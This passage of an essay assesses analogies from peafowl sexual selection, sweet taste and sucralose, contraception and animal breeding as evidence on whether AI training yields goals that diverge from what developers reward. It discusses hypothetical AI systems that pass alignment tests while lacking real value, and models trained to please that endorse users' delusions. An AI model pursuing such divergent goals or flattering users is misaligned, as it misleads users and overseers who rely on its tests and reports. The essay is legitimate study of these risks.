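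Dakin and Montgomerie propose that peahens reject males with far too few eyespots and ignore the count among the rest. They found that adult males grow about 165 to 170 eyespots, with little variation, and that most differences between males come from feathers breaking or falling out. Cutting off 20 or more eyespots left a male with fewer than males usually display during courtship. NeuroDojo's *Not looking for tail revisited* (2011) puts such males in the bottom 10% of the reported range. If few males in a population have lost that many naturally, researchers will find no correlation between eyespot count and mating success, even though clipping a male's train would still reduce his matings.

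This threshold reconciles the experiments with the Japanese results, and Dakin and Montgomerie checked it by combining their data with earlier counts from Britain and France. But it can't explain how the train got so large, because it penalises males with damaged trains without giving any advantage to a male who grows a few extra eyespots. Peahens may have chosen differently in the past, or may now be choosing by some other feature of the train.

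The colour of the eyespots may influence which males peahens choose. Loyau, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Iridescent structurally based coloration of eyespots correlates with mating success*, linked mating success to the eyespots' iridescence. Movement may matter too. *Biomechanics of the Peacock's Display* reports that the eyespots stay almost still while the male rattles his train, because tiny structures lock the barbs of each eyespot together. The surrounding barbs are loose, so a peahen sees steady patches of colour against a moving background.

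The way the feathers grow may explain why eyespot number varies so little. *A long tail of truth and beauty* (2025) describes museum specimens in which the train feathers grow from alternating rows of 10 and 11. On this account, a male gains eyespots a row at a time as he ages, and genes cannot add or remove a single eyespot. If so, even a strong preference among peahens for more eyespots could not increase the number now, because selection needs heritable variation. The evidence is preliminary. Only a few specimens had the base of the tail intact, and two of the article's three reviewers approved it only with reservations.

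### What the train costs

Darwin thought the train must make peacocks easier prey for "any prowling tiger-cat". Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same assumption when they say that nobody would have predicted the tail. There is little evidence for it. Foxes killed five of the males that Petrie had been watching at Whipsnade. Four of the five had not mated in the previous season, although two-thirds of the males had. The victims also had shorter trains than the survivors. In the Japanese population, according to NeuroDojo (2008), tail length was correlated with predation, and longer-tailed males were apparently at greater risk. That result also rests on few deaths, and the post points out that the oldest males might have both the longest trains and the most trouble escaping.

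Such comparisons cannot measure the train's burden anyway, because a strong male may outlive his weaker neighbours even if his long train puts him at greater risk than a short one would. A better test is to compare how birds move with and without their trains. Askew (2014) studied take-off flight and Thavarajah and colleagues (2016) studied walking and running, and both found less of a burden than people commonly assume. The train might still take a lot of resources to grow, or make a male easier for predators to see, but its appearance alone is not enough evidence that it is a ruinous ornament.

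### The train as a failed proxy

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues compare sexual selection to a rat cull that backfired. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for dead rats, and later for the tails alone. People delivered thousands of tails. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, perhaps because their captors had released them to breed. Some residents had also started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers let their rats go, and the city had more rats than before.

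The article describes such cases with four terms. A regulator has a goal but cannot observe it well enough to reward it directly, so it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Neither the regulator nor the agents needs to be conscious. Saying that a peahen has a goal only means that she acts as if she had one.

| | Hanoi | Schools | Peafowl |
|---|---|---|---|
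| Regulator | Colonial government | Governments and funders | Peahens |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Knowledge and skills | Fit mates and offspring |
| Agents | Residents | Teachers and schools | Peacocks |
| Proxy | Rat tails | Test scores | The train |

John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents gain or lose something depending on it and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal equally well. When people were paid for rat tails, they could get them by killing wild rats, which reduced the number of rats, or by farming rats, which increased it. The payment gave people a reason to find the easier method. In peafowl, a gene that improved a male's general health might give him both a better train and healthier sons, while another gene might only lengthen his feathers. If peahens judge by the train alone, their choices favour both genes.

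John and colleagues use "failure" to mean any divergence between proxy and goal, and they don't think it is inevitable. Peahens fooled by showy but sickly males would have weaker young, so selection should favour peahens that judge by signs that are harder to fake. Predators also limit how cumbersome an ornament can become. John and colleagues call this kind of restraint from a higher level a "proxy cascade", and compare it to a market that bankrupts a company whose managers reward the wrong things.

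Red and yellow colours are a clearer example of a signal that can mislead than the peacock's train is. Many female birds and fish prefer males coloured by carotenoids, pigments that many biologists consider a reliable sign of condition. Some male fish make other red pigments instead, which may be easier to make, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. Females cannot always tell the difference. Biologists can measure the carotenoids separately from the colour, and so check whether the colour still reflects the amount of pigment. With the train, they still disagree about which feature peahens judge.

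### The proxy treadmill

If regulators respond when a proxy gets worse, the result may be an arms race, which John and colleagues call the "proxy treadmill". Agents find easier ways to produce the proxy, and regulators then demand more of it or add new requirements. John and colleagues predict that such systems will be unstable and that their signals will grow and become more complicated. They cite the peacock's tail as an example of both, because of its size and intricate shapes.

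The most detailed case is pregnancy. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate embryos evolved a hormone that imitates it, and mothers came to require more of it. Over several rounds, embryos evolved to produce very large amounts of the hormone, in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

The treadmill requires only a conflict of interest between poor-quality males, who gain by looking better than they are, and females, who gain by detecting the deception. Unlike Fisher's runaway, it doesn't depend on offspring inheriting the ornament and the preference together. John and colleagues treat Fisher's process as one possible form of the treadmill.

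A commentary published with their article points out that a treadmill does not have to start. Whether it does depends on how quickly females change their preferences, how quickly males put more resources into the signal, and how quickly the signal becomes easier to produce. If a signal stays hard to produce and females soon stop responding to inflated versions, it can remain reliable. If males find easier ways to produce it, and do so as fast as they enlarge it, even a signal that was hard to produce at first can become inflated.

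Dakin and Montgomerie's results could be the outcome of an evolutionary treadmill. Peahens may have chosen males by their number of eyespots, then turned to colour or vigour once nearly every adult male had about 165 and the number no longer distinguished them. But nobody has observed that sequence in peafowl, and a limit on how the feathers grow would explain the uniform numbers just as well.

### Whose goal the train might fail

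According to another commentary on the article, the proxy has not failed in runaway selection, because a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, not to have the healthiest sons. A healthy but plain son will give her few grandchildren if few females will mate with him.

Suppose 60% of plain sons survive to breed and father 5 chicks each, while only 40% of showy sons survive but father 10 each. A plain son then gives his mother 3 grandchildren on average, and a showy son gives her 4. A peahen who chooses a showy mate therefore has more grandchildren, even though her sons are more likely to die before breeding. If other peahens lost interest in trains and surviving showy males fathered only 5 chicks each, a showy son would give her 2 grandchildren on average, and she would do better with a plain mate.

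The objection holds while trains are still getting longer, but in Lande's model it applies only partly once they stop. In the earlier worked example, the population settled with an average ornament of 10. In the version where a male's attractiveness rises exponentially with his ornament, a male with an ornament of 0 would be about 150 times as likely to survive as an average male but about 1/22,000 as attractive. He would leave less than 1% as many young as the average male, so a peahen who chose him for his health would be making a bad mistake. A male with an ornament of 12 would be about seven times as attractive as the average male but 11% as likely to survive, and would leave about 18% fewer young.

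The pattern doesn't depend on the example's round numbers. At equilibrium, females still prefer larger-than-average ornaments, although choosing them no longer brings more grandchildren. Among the males a peahen is likely to meet, the proxy, ornament size, no longer predicts success even at the goal the commentary attributes to her.

John and colleagues describe that goal inconsistently, as the fitness of the mate, the quality of the offspring, or the fitness of the offspring. A runaway may serve the goal well if an offspring's fitness includes its success in attracting mates, but it may defeat the goal if quality means health. This matters because, by their own account, a claim of proxy failure always depends on a goal at a specific level.

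By the standard of reproductive fitness, the train is a success if the extra matings it brings outweigh the deaths it causes, because a gene that lengthens it will then spread. If the goal is sons who survive, runaway theory predicts a failure, but Petrie's breeding experiment suggests otherwise, since the young of males with large eyespots survived better. If the goal is the survival of the species, the train might be a failure even while it spreads. John and colleagues cite Prum's idea of "evolutionary decadence", in which female preferences produce ornaments so extreme that they may make extinction more likely. But nothing in the process selects for the survival of the species. Peahens choose mates without regard to it, and a gene can spread through a population that is heading for extinction.

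A writer who calls the train optimisation gone wrong therefore has to say which goal it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this when they use it only as an example of a surprising trait. Showing that the train failed by the standard of fitness would require evidence that males with larger trains leave fewer descendants. The Japanese study comes closest, since it found no mating advantage and some sign of greater predation. But if peahens there ignore the train, it is no longer a proxy in John and colleagues' sense, because peahens are not using it to choose mates.

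## Human appetites and contraception as evidence about trained goals

Biologists still disagree about whether the peacock's train lowers its owner's fitness, so contraception is a better example of a goal that differs from the criterion that selected for it. People who use contraception to avoid ever having children know what it does, go to some trouble to get it, and leave no descendants, so they are clearly pursuing something other than reproductive fitness.

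### Why people have many wants and no wish for fitness

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that individual organisms are best thought of as executers of adaptations "rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a mechanism, such as the eye, that spread because it solved a problem affecting reproduction. Selection changes which mechanisms a species inherits, but it cannot adjust what one person does in a particular situation.

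Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt helps Susan leave more offspring. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited people's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. That question can have a good answer even if the salt is bad for Susan. They accept that some of our mechanisms pursue goals, but these are goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

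In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that when an animal's behaviour helps it reproduce today, this is because today's conditions resemble ancestral ones in the respects its mechanisms depend on. They disagreed with colleagues who explained behaviour by its present benefits. One of these, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that the varied social behaviour within a species might come from a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Tooby and Cosmides thought that such ideas confuse selection's tendency to raise fitness with a goal that animals themselves pursue.

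Couples who use the pill are a counterexample to the claim that organisms maximise the fitness they *expect*. On that view, modern conditions only make organisms' expectations wrong, just as a chess program can lose while playing to win. This may fairly describe an animal that has been fooled, but couples on the pill correctly expect not to have a child, and take it for that reason.

Selection never produced a plain wish for fitness, and Tooby and Cosmides thought that such a goal was probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky borrowed their phrase for the title of a 2007 post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, but in *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same month, he holds that an agent with only that wish is possible in principle. It would not need an appetite, because it would eat if it knew that starving would end its chances of reproducing. Somebody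 alive today probably understands evolutionary theory and wants as many copies of his genes as possible, which also counts against the idea that no mind could hold the goal.

Yudkowsky's explanation is historical, like the one he and Soares give for the squirrel's urge to hoard. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any human ancestor could make long-term plans. The reward had to come soon after the behaviour, because an animal couldn't learn from one that came only when it had grandchildren. So animals evolved separate rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings and having sex, all behaviours that had usually led to offspring in the long run.

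When the ancestors of humans became better at planning, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Selection works through small changes that each have to increase fitness by themselves, and this was a small change, whereas replacing all the old rewards with the explicit aim of maximising fitness would have been a large one. That aim would also have required knowledge that nobody had. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and the part that relatives play in fitness for only a few decades. Yudkowsky thinks an agent who set out to maximise fitness without understanding things like reciprocal altruism would have failed badly.

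The disagreement between him and Tooby and Cosmides affects what we can learn about AI from the human case. If fitness is too remote and abstract for any mind to pursue, the problem was specific to fitness, and developers who reward something more concrete might avoid it. If the problem was that rewards came long before understanding, we need to know which of the two an AI model acquires first.

### From the sweet receptor to sucralose

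The receptor for sweetness sits on cells in the taste buds and consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. When a sugar such as sucrose binds to it, the cell sends a signal that the brain registers as pleasant, and the person wants more of the food. The receptor does not measure energy. Fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as sugar but hardly affects the receptor.

For most of human history this did not matter much. Calories were scarce, and the sweet things people found were mostly fruit and honey, which supplied them. Seeking sweetness and seeking sugar for its energy would have led people to much the same food, so selection could barely distinguish between the two, just as training in the maze could barely distinguish between seeking doors and seeking red things. *IABIED Book Review* also mentions a bias towards simplicity, which makes a simple proxy more likely to win than a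 complicated criterion when both fit past conditions equally well.

Sugar has since become cheap, so our evolved liking for it now leads many people to eat more than is good for them. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky traces how wanting chocolate can lead to eating it, getting fat, going on fewer dates and having fewer children. He also points out that a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate.

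Chemists also learned to produce sweetness without sugar. Sucralose is sucrose with three of its hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen atom joined to a hydrogen atom) replaced by chlorine atoms. It still activates the sweet taste receptor, tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, and mostly passes through the body unabsorbed. A can of cola contains about 39 grams of sugar and 140 calories. Replacing the sugar with about 65 milligrams of sucralose would keep the drink as sweet, with almost no calories.

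*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's use of sucralose as an example, because selection favoured calories only as a means to reproduction. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar damages health and fertility, so replacing it with sucralose brings people closer to what selection favoured. The reviewer adds that nobody has developed a boundless desire for sucralose, and doubts that eating it keeps people from getting enough food or having children.

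I think the objection is right about the harm, which ice cream would have illustrated better. Sucralose still shows that people like the sweet taste itself, because they go on enjoying it when they know it brings no energy. The reviewer's last point also shows an advantage of having many wants. Sucralose satisfies the desire for sweetness but not hunger, so someone who lived on it would soon want something else.

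### What diet could have foretold

Other animals help show how much of this anyone could have predicted. Cats are indifferent to sugar. In 2005 Xia Li and colleagues found that the cat gene for T1R2, part of the sweet receptor, is missing 247 letters of DNA, so cats cannot make a working receptor. Tigers and cheetahs have the same deletion. A biologist who knew only that cats live on meat could have guessed that they might lose their taste for sugar, since a mutation that breaks an unused receptor does little harm. She could not have worked out from the diet which gene had broken or how. The gene may instead have broken first and made the ancestors of cats keener on meat.

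Hummingbirds are the opposite case. They live largely on nectar, though their closest relatives, the swifts, eat insects. Birds in general lack the gene for T1R2, so it was unclear how hummingbirds taste sugar. In 2014 Maude Baldwin and colleagues found that they use a different receptor, made of T1R1 and T1R3, which detects the savoury taste of amino acids in other vertebrates but has changed in hummingbirds to respond to sugars. Someone who knew the diet could predict that hummingbirds would like sugar, but not that they would taste it with a converted savoury receptor.

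That detail determines which substances can fool the animal. Aspartame tastes sweet to people, but the hummingbirds in Baldwin's feeding tests showed little interest in it. Knowing that both species benefit from sugar would not help anyone predict this difference. Until recently, people lacked the relevant knowledge even about themselves. Biologists identified the human sweet receptor only around 2001, more than a century after a chemist discovered saccharin by accident in 1879.

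In a comment on the economist Robin Hanson's review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder argues that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were predictable in kind. He reasons that an agent with limited powers needs detectors for the subgoals that matter to it, such as finding food. These detectors will check only a few features and will be precise only about distinctions that mattered in the past, so new things that share those features should set them off. If that is right, he adds, researchers should be able to predict many similar failures in AI systems, and then prevent them or keep the systems away from inputs that would cause them.

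Erich Grunewald replied that this works for the simple cases but not for the peacock's tail, or for poetry, chess, comedy and monasteries. He allowed that Lieder's account might still let us predict that failures are likely, but not which ones. The taste receptors support a position between the two. A biologist using Lieder's reasoning would have expected that some calorie-free substance could taste sweet, but would have had to study the receptor or taste a lot of chemicals to find out which one.

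### Contraception and the fall in births

Sexual desire responds to a partner's attractiveness and the pleasure of sex, and for most of history these led to children often enough that our ancestors did not need a further check on whether a particular act could lead to conception. An instinctive dislike of condoms could not have evolved before condoms existed. Once people had reliable contraception, they could satisfy the desire without having children, even though the desire had spread because it led to children.

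The United Nations' 2024 population estimates put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady without migration. Some of the lowest rates are in rich countries such as South Korea and Italy, where parents could feed far more children than their ancestors could.

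Contraception explains only part of low fertility. French couples were already having fewer children in the early nineteenth century, long before the pill. People also want money, free time, education and the respect of others. These wants once went along with having children but now often conflict with it, so a full account of low fertility has to include them. How people will settle such a conflict is harder to predict than whether they will enjoy a new sweetener.

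A small family can be a good reproductive strategy because the parents can do more for each child, but the advantage has to show up in later generations. A couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with six only if their children have, on average, three times as many offspring. Where nearly all children survive and most adults have one or two of their own, small families are unlikely to make up that difference.

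Selection is still acting on humans, so the gap may narrow. Suppose a tenth of women have an inherited disposition to have three children, the rest average 1.5, and daughters always take after their mothers. If two children per woman keep the population steady, the first group grows by half each generation and the second shrinks by a quarter. The total falls by 28% over three generations, then recovers almost completely by the fifth, when 78% of women have the disposition. Real children resemble their parents far less closely, so any recovery would be much slower. The disposition might be a fondness for babies or a dislike of contraception, so the population could recover without anyone having fitness as a goal.

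### Whether humans count as a failure

Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view in his 2023 post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The fear, as he describes it, is that a mesa-optimiser will take over and bring about a bad outcome by the standard of the process that produced it. Evolution produced human brains, and humans have done very well by its standard, with a population of more than 8 billion compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If the rise of human intelligence had been a disaster for human genes, we would expect human numbers to have collapsed.

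Human wants have stayed close enough to reproduction for the species to multiply enormously, even as farming, cities and medicine changed how people live. Most people still want sex, children and status, and parents make large sacrifices for their children without needing a theory of genetics. This is a serious objection to presenting humans as a catastrophe for their genes.

Population size, though, is a poor measure of what people want. It rose mainly because fewer children died, and birth rates fell as people gained more control over how many children they had. Few men donate to every sperm bank that will take them, as a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would. Population size is also a poor guide to what will happen when conditions next change. In the same UN estimates, the world's population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then declines.

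So Cannell and his opponents can agree on the facts but apply different standards for success. The human case is mildly encouraging if a developer would accept an AI that has goals of its own but keeps producing roughly the intended results. If the developer needs an AI that still aims at the intended result after it gains the power to do otherwise, contraception is a bad sign.

Others deny that evolution had a target that humans could have missed. Kaj Sotala's 2023 post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes this view, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* responds to it and other posts. Tooby and Cosmides would agree that evolution's goal is only a metaphor. But the comparison with AI doesn't depend on evolution having a goal, since a loss function has none either. It needs a process that changes a system according to some score, and a system that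 then pursues something else. The comparison leaves out AI developers' intentions, so contraception provides no evidence about whether the score they choose will capture what they intend.

### Knowing the criterion and wanting it

The most important difference between human evolution and language model training may be that no human ancestor could think about fitness. Selection could not favour people who wanted fitness over people who wanted food and sex, because nobody had the idea. Before developers reward a language model for being helpful, it has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including plenty about what people value and what AI companies are trying to build. Training could therefore make use of an idea the model already has. Yudkowsky's own account is that humans ended up with separate wants partly because rewards came long before understanding, and the order is closer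 to the reverse for these models.

One reply is that people can understand what selection favoured without wanting it. People now know what it favoured, and almost none of them have made it their goal. Yudkowsky imagines them asking where the fun would be in that. But these people already had their wants when they learned about evolution, and learning about it didn't change their genes. Their indifference shows that a mind can know the criterion it was selected by and not care about it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the idea had been available throughout the process that shaped their wants.

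A better reply is that the model has also learned about rival goals, such as winning raters' approval. I think the comparison is still weaker, because the intended goal is available to the model in a way that fitness never was to humans, which removes one of the causes that kept them from wanting fitness. The other cause remains, because two goals can still fit the same conditions.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison for a different reason. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They argue that selection has only coarse control over motives, because the genome contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. They think learning within a lifetime is more like gradient descent and has more predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will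 probably come to condemn it too.

Finer control over the brain would not by itself have made people prefer sugar to sucralose. Even if selection could have adjusted every connection in the brain, it could not have favoured that preference before anyone had encountered sucralose. A wider range of experience would have helped. If ancestral forests had been full of sweet fruit with no calories, selection might have favoured people who could taste the difference. *IABIED Book Review* mentions more varied training data as one remedy for the same problem in AI. Unlike natural selection, developers can train a model on invented situations it has not yet met, but they have to think of those situations first.

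Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book's chapter on training offers parables and almost no experiments on AI models. The criticism is fair, since the argument relies on analogies to ice cream and peacocks. If present training methods produce strange motives, researchers can look for them in present models.

### How much one species can show

Humans are the only known case of an outer process producing minds that can understand the criterion that shaped them. Squirrels and beavers show that animals pursue proxies for fitness, but they can't consider fitness itself and decide against it. Billions of people don't count as billions of separate trials, because they inherited their desires from the same ancestors.

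Contraception is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system must end up wanting whatever its training rewarded. It's much less useful for estimating how often goals diverge from what was rewarded. Suppose that an unknown share *p* of training processes, counting evolution as one, produces minds whose goals diverge in this way, and that we initially consider every value of *p* equally likely. After one case of divergence, our best estimate of *p* is two-thirds, but the central 95% interval runs from 16% to 99%. Applying even this estimate to AI assumes that evolution and AI training are samples from the same population, which Barnett and his colleagues deny.

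We also can't predict from one case how large the divergence will be. In his 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished an AI that is imperfectly aligned from one misaligned badly enough to be catastrophic. Human wants are an example of imperfect alignment if we judge by Cannell's population figures, and perhaps of something worse if we judge by South Korea's birth rates.

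Hanson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves far too much. If we can't predict what a mind will want once conditions change, and if most of the things it might want would lead it to kill anyone weaker, then we should fear our own distant descendants as much as we fear AI. They too will have changed through selection and training, and they will be more powerful than we are. Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it may change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He answers that culture can also change human values fairly quickly and already makes us quite pliable.

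One can accept Hanson's conclusion and also worry about distant descendants. But he does identify a step for which human appetites provide no evidence, the one from strange goals to human extinction. People want sweetness without calories and sex without children, but most of them have no wish to harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that an AI with strange goals would have little use for humans and enough power to act on that.

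## Breeding animals for one trait and getting others

Animal breeders have a goal, choose which animals reproduce, look at the offspring, and can change their criteria in the next generation. In these respects they resemble AI developers more than anything in the wild does. Nobody oversaw the selection that gave people a taste for sugar, for example. Agricultural scientists have also measured the traits breeders got besides the ones they wanted.

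Darwin discussed breeding first in *On the Origin of Species* to prepare readers for natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine*, he began with "methodical selection", in which a breeder deliberately aims at a result. He then moved to "unconscious selection", in which people simply keep the animals they like best, and finally to natural selection, in which no one chooses. He thought breeders were limited to "external and visible characters". For most of history, breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance, and Boudry and Friederich compare them to AI developers who cannot follow the inner workings of their models. Breeding worked anyway, with occasional accidents such as potato varieties that turned out poisonous.

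### The case for comparing training to breeding

The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent to the wrong kind of selection. Developers choose the text a model learns from and the tasks on which it earns rewards, much as breeders choose the conditions their animals live in. Dogs had to do well around people, not in every possible environment, and mostly they do. Compared with wolves, they have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong response of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, to human faces. According to the post, the breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression.

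On this view, contraception is the wrong test, because criticising people for not wanting to maximise their fitness is like criticising a language model for not trying to maximise its reward in every possible situation. It is more useful to ask whether the animal or model turned out as the breeder or developer intended. The post also argues that the breeding analogy has an advantage over the comparison with learning within a lifetime, which Barnett and colleagues favour. People can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, and cruelty sometimes feels good, whereas a developer can choose what to reward.

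Even according to the post, dogs offer limited reassurance, because a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with better ones, designed to love it and play with it more than any human could. This is much the same worry that contraception raises, because dogs have only ever behaved well while people controlled the food, the doors and the breeding.

The post also goes too far when it says that developers completely control what they reward. They can reward only what they can measure, and in the post's own example, training a model to be enjoyable to talk to can lead it to endorse a user's delusions.

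In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated this problem with populations of imaginary models. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had one score on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. Models with better test scores left more copies. The final population's real value averaged about 0.40 when test score and real value were perfectly correlated, and about −0.03 when they were unrelated. The test scores ended up at around 0.4 in both cases, so someone who saw only those scores could not have told the two populations apart. Eicher set the correlations by hand, so the simulation does not show how well real tests track what developers care about.

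### The breeder's equation

Breeders do have a way to forecast the side effects that genetic covariance causes. It is the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δ*z* = *Gβ*

Δ*z* lists how much the average of each trait changes in one generation. The selection gradient, *β*, lists how strongly the breeder selects on each trait directly. *G* is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. For two traits, the equation becomes:

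Δ*z*₁ = *G*₁₁*β*₁ + *G*₁₂*β*₂

Δ*z*₂ = *G*₁₂*β*₁ + *G*₂₂*β*₂

Suppose both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.6. The breeder selects on the first trait with a strength of 0.5 and ignores the second.

Δ*z*₁ = 1 × 0.5 + (−0.6) × 0 = 0.5

Δ*z*₂ = (−0.6) × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = −0.3

The first trait rises by 0.5, and the second falls by 0.3 although nobody selected on it. Lande's equations for the ornament and the preference have the same form, with selection acting only on the ornament.

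A breeder who knows the covariance can stop the second trait from falling by selecting on it too, but this slows progress on the first. Selecting on the second trait with a strength of 0.3 holds it steady, and the first then rises by only 0.32 a generation.

The harder part is finding out the covariance, because the way two traits go together in living animals can be misleading. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the formula that relates the correlation a farmer can see to the genetic correlation behind it. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each trait is genetic. In the example, the genetic correlation is −0.6. If good feeding and housing improve both traits, so that the environmental correlation is 0.4, the visible correlation is

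0.25 × (−0.6) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.15

The farmer would see that animals with more of the first trait tend to have slightly more of the second. But when the farmer selected for the first trait, the second would decline.

Researchers estimate the genetic correlation by comparing relatives or running selection experiments. Rauw and colleagues point out that these estimates are seldom precise and can differ between populations. In one study of several thousand pigs of each breed, the genetic correlation between leanness and sound legs was −0.43 in Landrace pigs and −0.09 in Yorkshires. Other things being equal, a breeder who used the Landrace figure to plan for Yorkshires would overestimate the damage to their legs nearly fivefold.

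To make such forecasts, an AI developer would need something comparable to *G*, meaning measurements of which behaviours shift together when training changes one of them. The breeding analogy suggests what to measure but doesn't supply the measurements.

### Side effects on the farm

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. Breeders had largely got what they selected for. In 1960 a meat chicken needed 2.5 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of weight it gained, and by 1996 it needed 1.83. One study attributed 85 to 90% of the increase in chickens' body weight to genetic selection. The animals had also changed in ways that nobody wanted:

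| Animals and what breeders selected for | Side effect | Selected animals | Comparison animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens, fast growth | Deaths by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Meat chickens, fast growth | A cartilage defect in the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys, weight at 16 weeks | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars, lean growth | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
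| Dairy cows, milk yield | Days from calving to the next conception | 217 | 74 |

The chicken comparison used a commercial strain from 1991 and a line that researchers had bred at random since 1957. The two came from different populations, so some of the difference may not be due to selection for growth. The cow figures come from a 20-year experiment but cover only ten animals in each group. A larger experiment with 625 cows found no significant difference in the same measure.

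The turkeys are the most extreme case. Males became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, so breeders turned to artificial insemination for the whole stock and went on selecting for weight. A wild population could never have evolved so far, because males that cannot mate leave no young. Someone who selects for a purpose can therefore remove a limit on a side effect as well as impose one.

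Selection can also produce the intended trait through a change that nobody chose. When researchers bred one line of chickens for high body weight and another for low, the heavy line grew partly because eating did not switch off the birds' hunger. On their first day of life, chicks from the light line could be force-fed 150% more food than they ate on their own. Chicks from the heavy line could not be overfed, apparently because they already ate as much as their guts would hold. Damage to the part of the brain that controls fullness made light hens obese but had no such effect on heavy hens, which suggests that selection had already impaired that region.

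Roberts, in *Side effects of selection in laboratory animals*, suggests something similar for mice. Selecting for higher body weight also tends to make mice fatter, particularly when they are older. Early growth requires a large appetite, which doesn't shrink enough when the growth of lean tissue slows. A researcher who understood this mechanism could have predicted the extra fat without measuring any covariances.

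Another explanation, which covers many side effects, is that an animal has limited resources. If selection directs more of them to milk or muscle, the animal has less left for fighting disease or coping with stress. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* notes that better feeding can postpone the problem until resources run short again. The explanation predicts that something will suffer, but not whether it will be the legs, the immune system or fertility.

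### How quickly breeders changed course

Dairy farming is a good test of whether breeders who can inspect the results of their selection will correct them. A review cited by Rauw and colleagues found little or no link between high milk yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970. Studies reported the link more often after 1975, as yields rose. A breeder who looked carefully for this side effect in the 1960s might well have found no sign of it.

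Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch site for agricultural knowledge, reports that since about 2000, when the fertility problems became apparent, breeders have given much more weight to health and reproduction. Breeders of other farm species made the same shift. Since around 2010, breeders have also been able to select animals directly on their DNA, which makes it easier to balance several traits.

The correction was slow and is still incomplete. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes frequent harm to animals' health and welfare, often worse in intensive systems. This is probably partly because farmers sell milk and meat, so a cow's sore leg costs them money only once it affects one or the other. Being able to inspect the animals helps only if somebody looks for the right problem and has a reason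 to act on it.

### Choosing hens by the cage

A breeder can sometimes remove a side effect by changing what she measures. A hen in a crowded cage may lay more eggs if she bullies the others, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers can end up selecting for aggression. Suppose that, in a cage of nine hens, a gene makes the hen that carries it lay 10 more eggs but makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will favour the gene, but if she compares whole cages she will select against it, because the cage as a whole lays 30 fewer eggs.

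In a study published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir housed hens in family groups and kept or rejected each group as a whole for breeding. Within a few generations, the annual death rate in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Egg production rose from 91 to 237 a year for each hen housed, largely because the hens lived longer.

Muir was still breeding for productive hens, and he didn't have to score aggression or know which genes caused it. But he had to realise that a hen's own output was a poor proxy for what she contributed to the cage. The equation with *G* would not have revealed this if he had measured only each hen's own traits, because the damage appeared in her neighbours.

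### Tame foxes and their tails

The most famous example of unplanned side effects is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He bred farmed silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness towards people. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups belonged to the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. These pups sought out human contact and whimpered for attention. White patches and curled tails were also more common in the tame population, and its hormones and breeding season had changed. Belyaev and Trut took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces much of the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that dogs, pigs and other domestic animals supposedly share.

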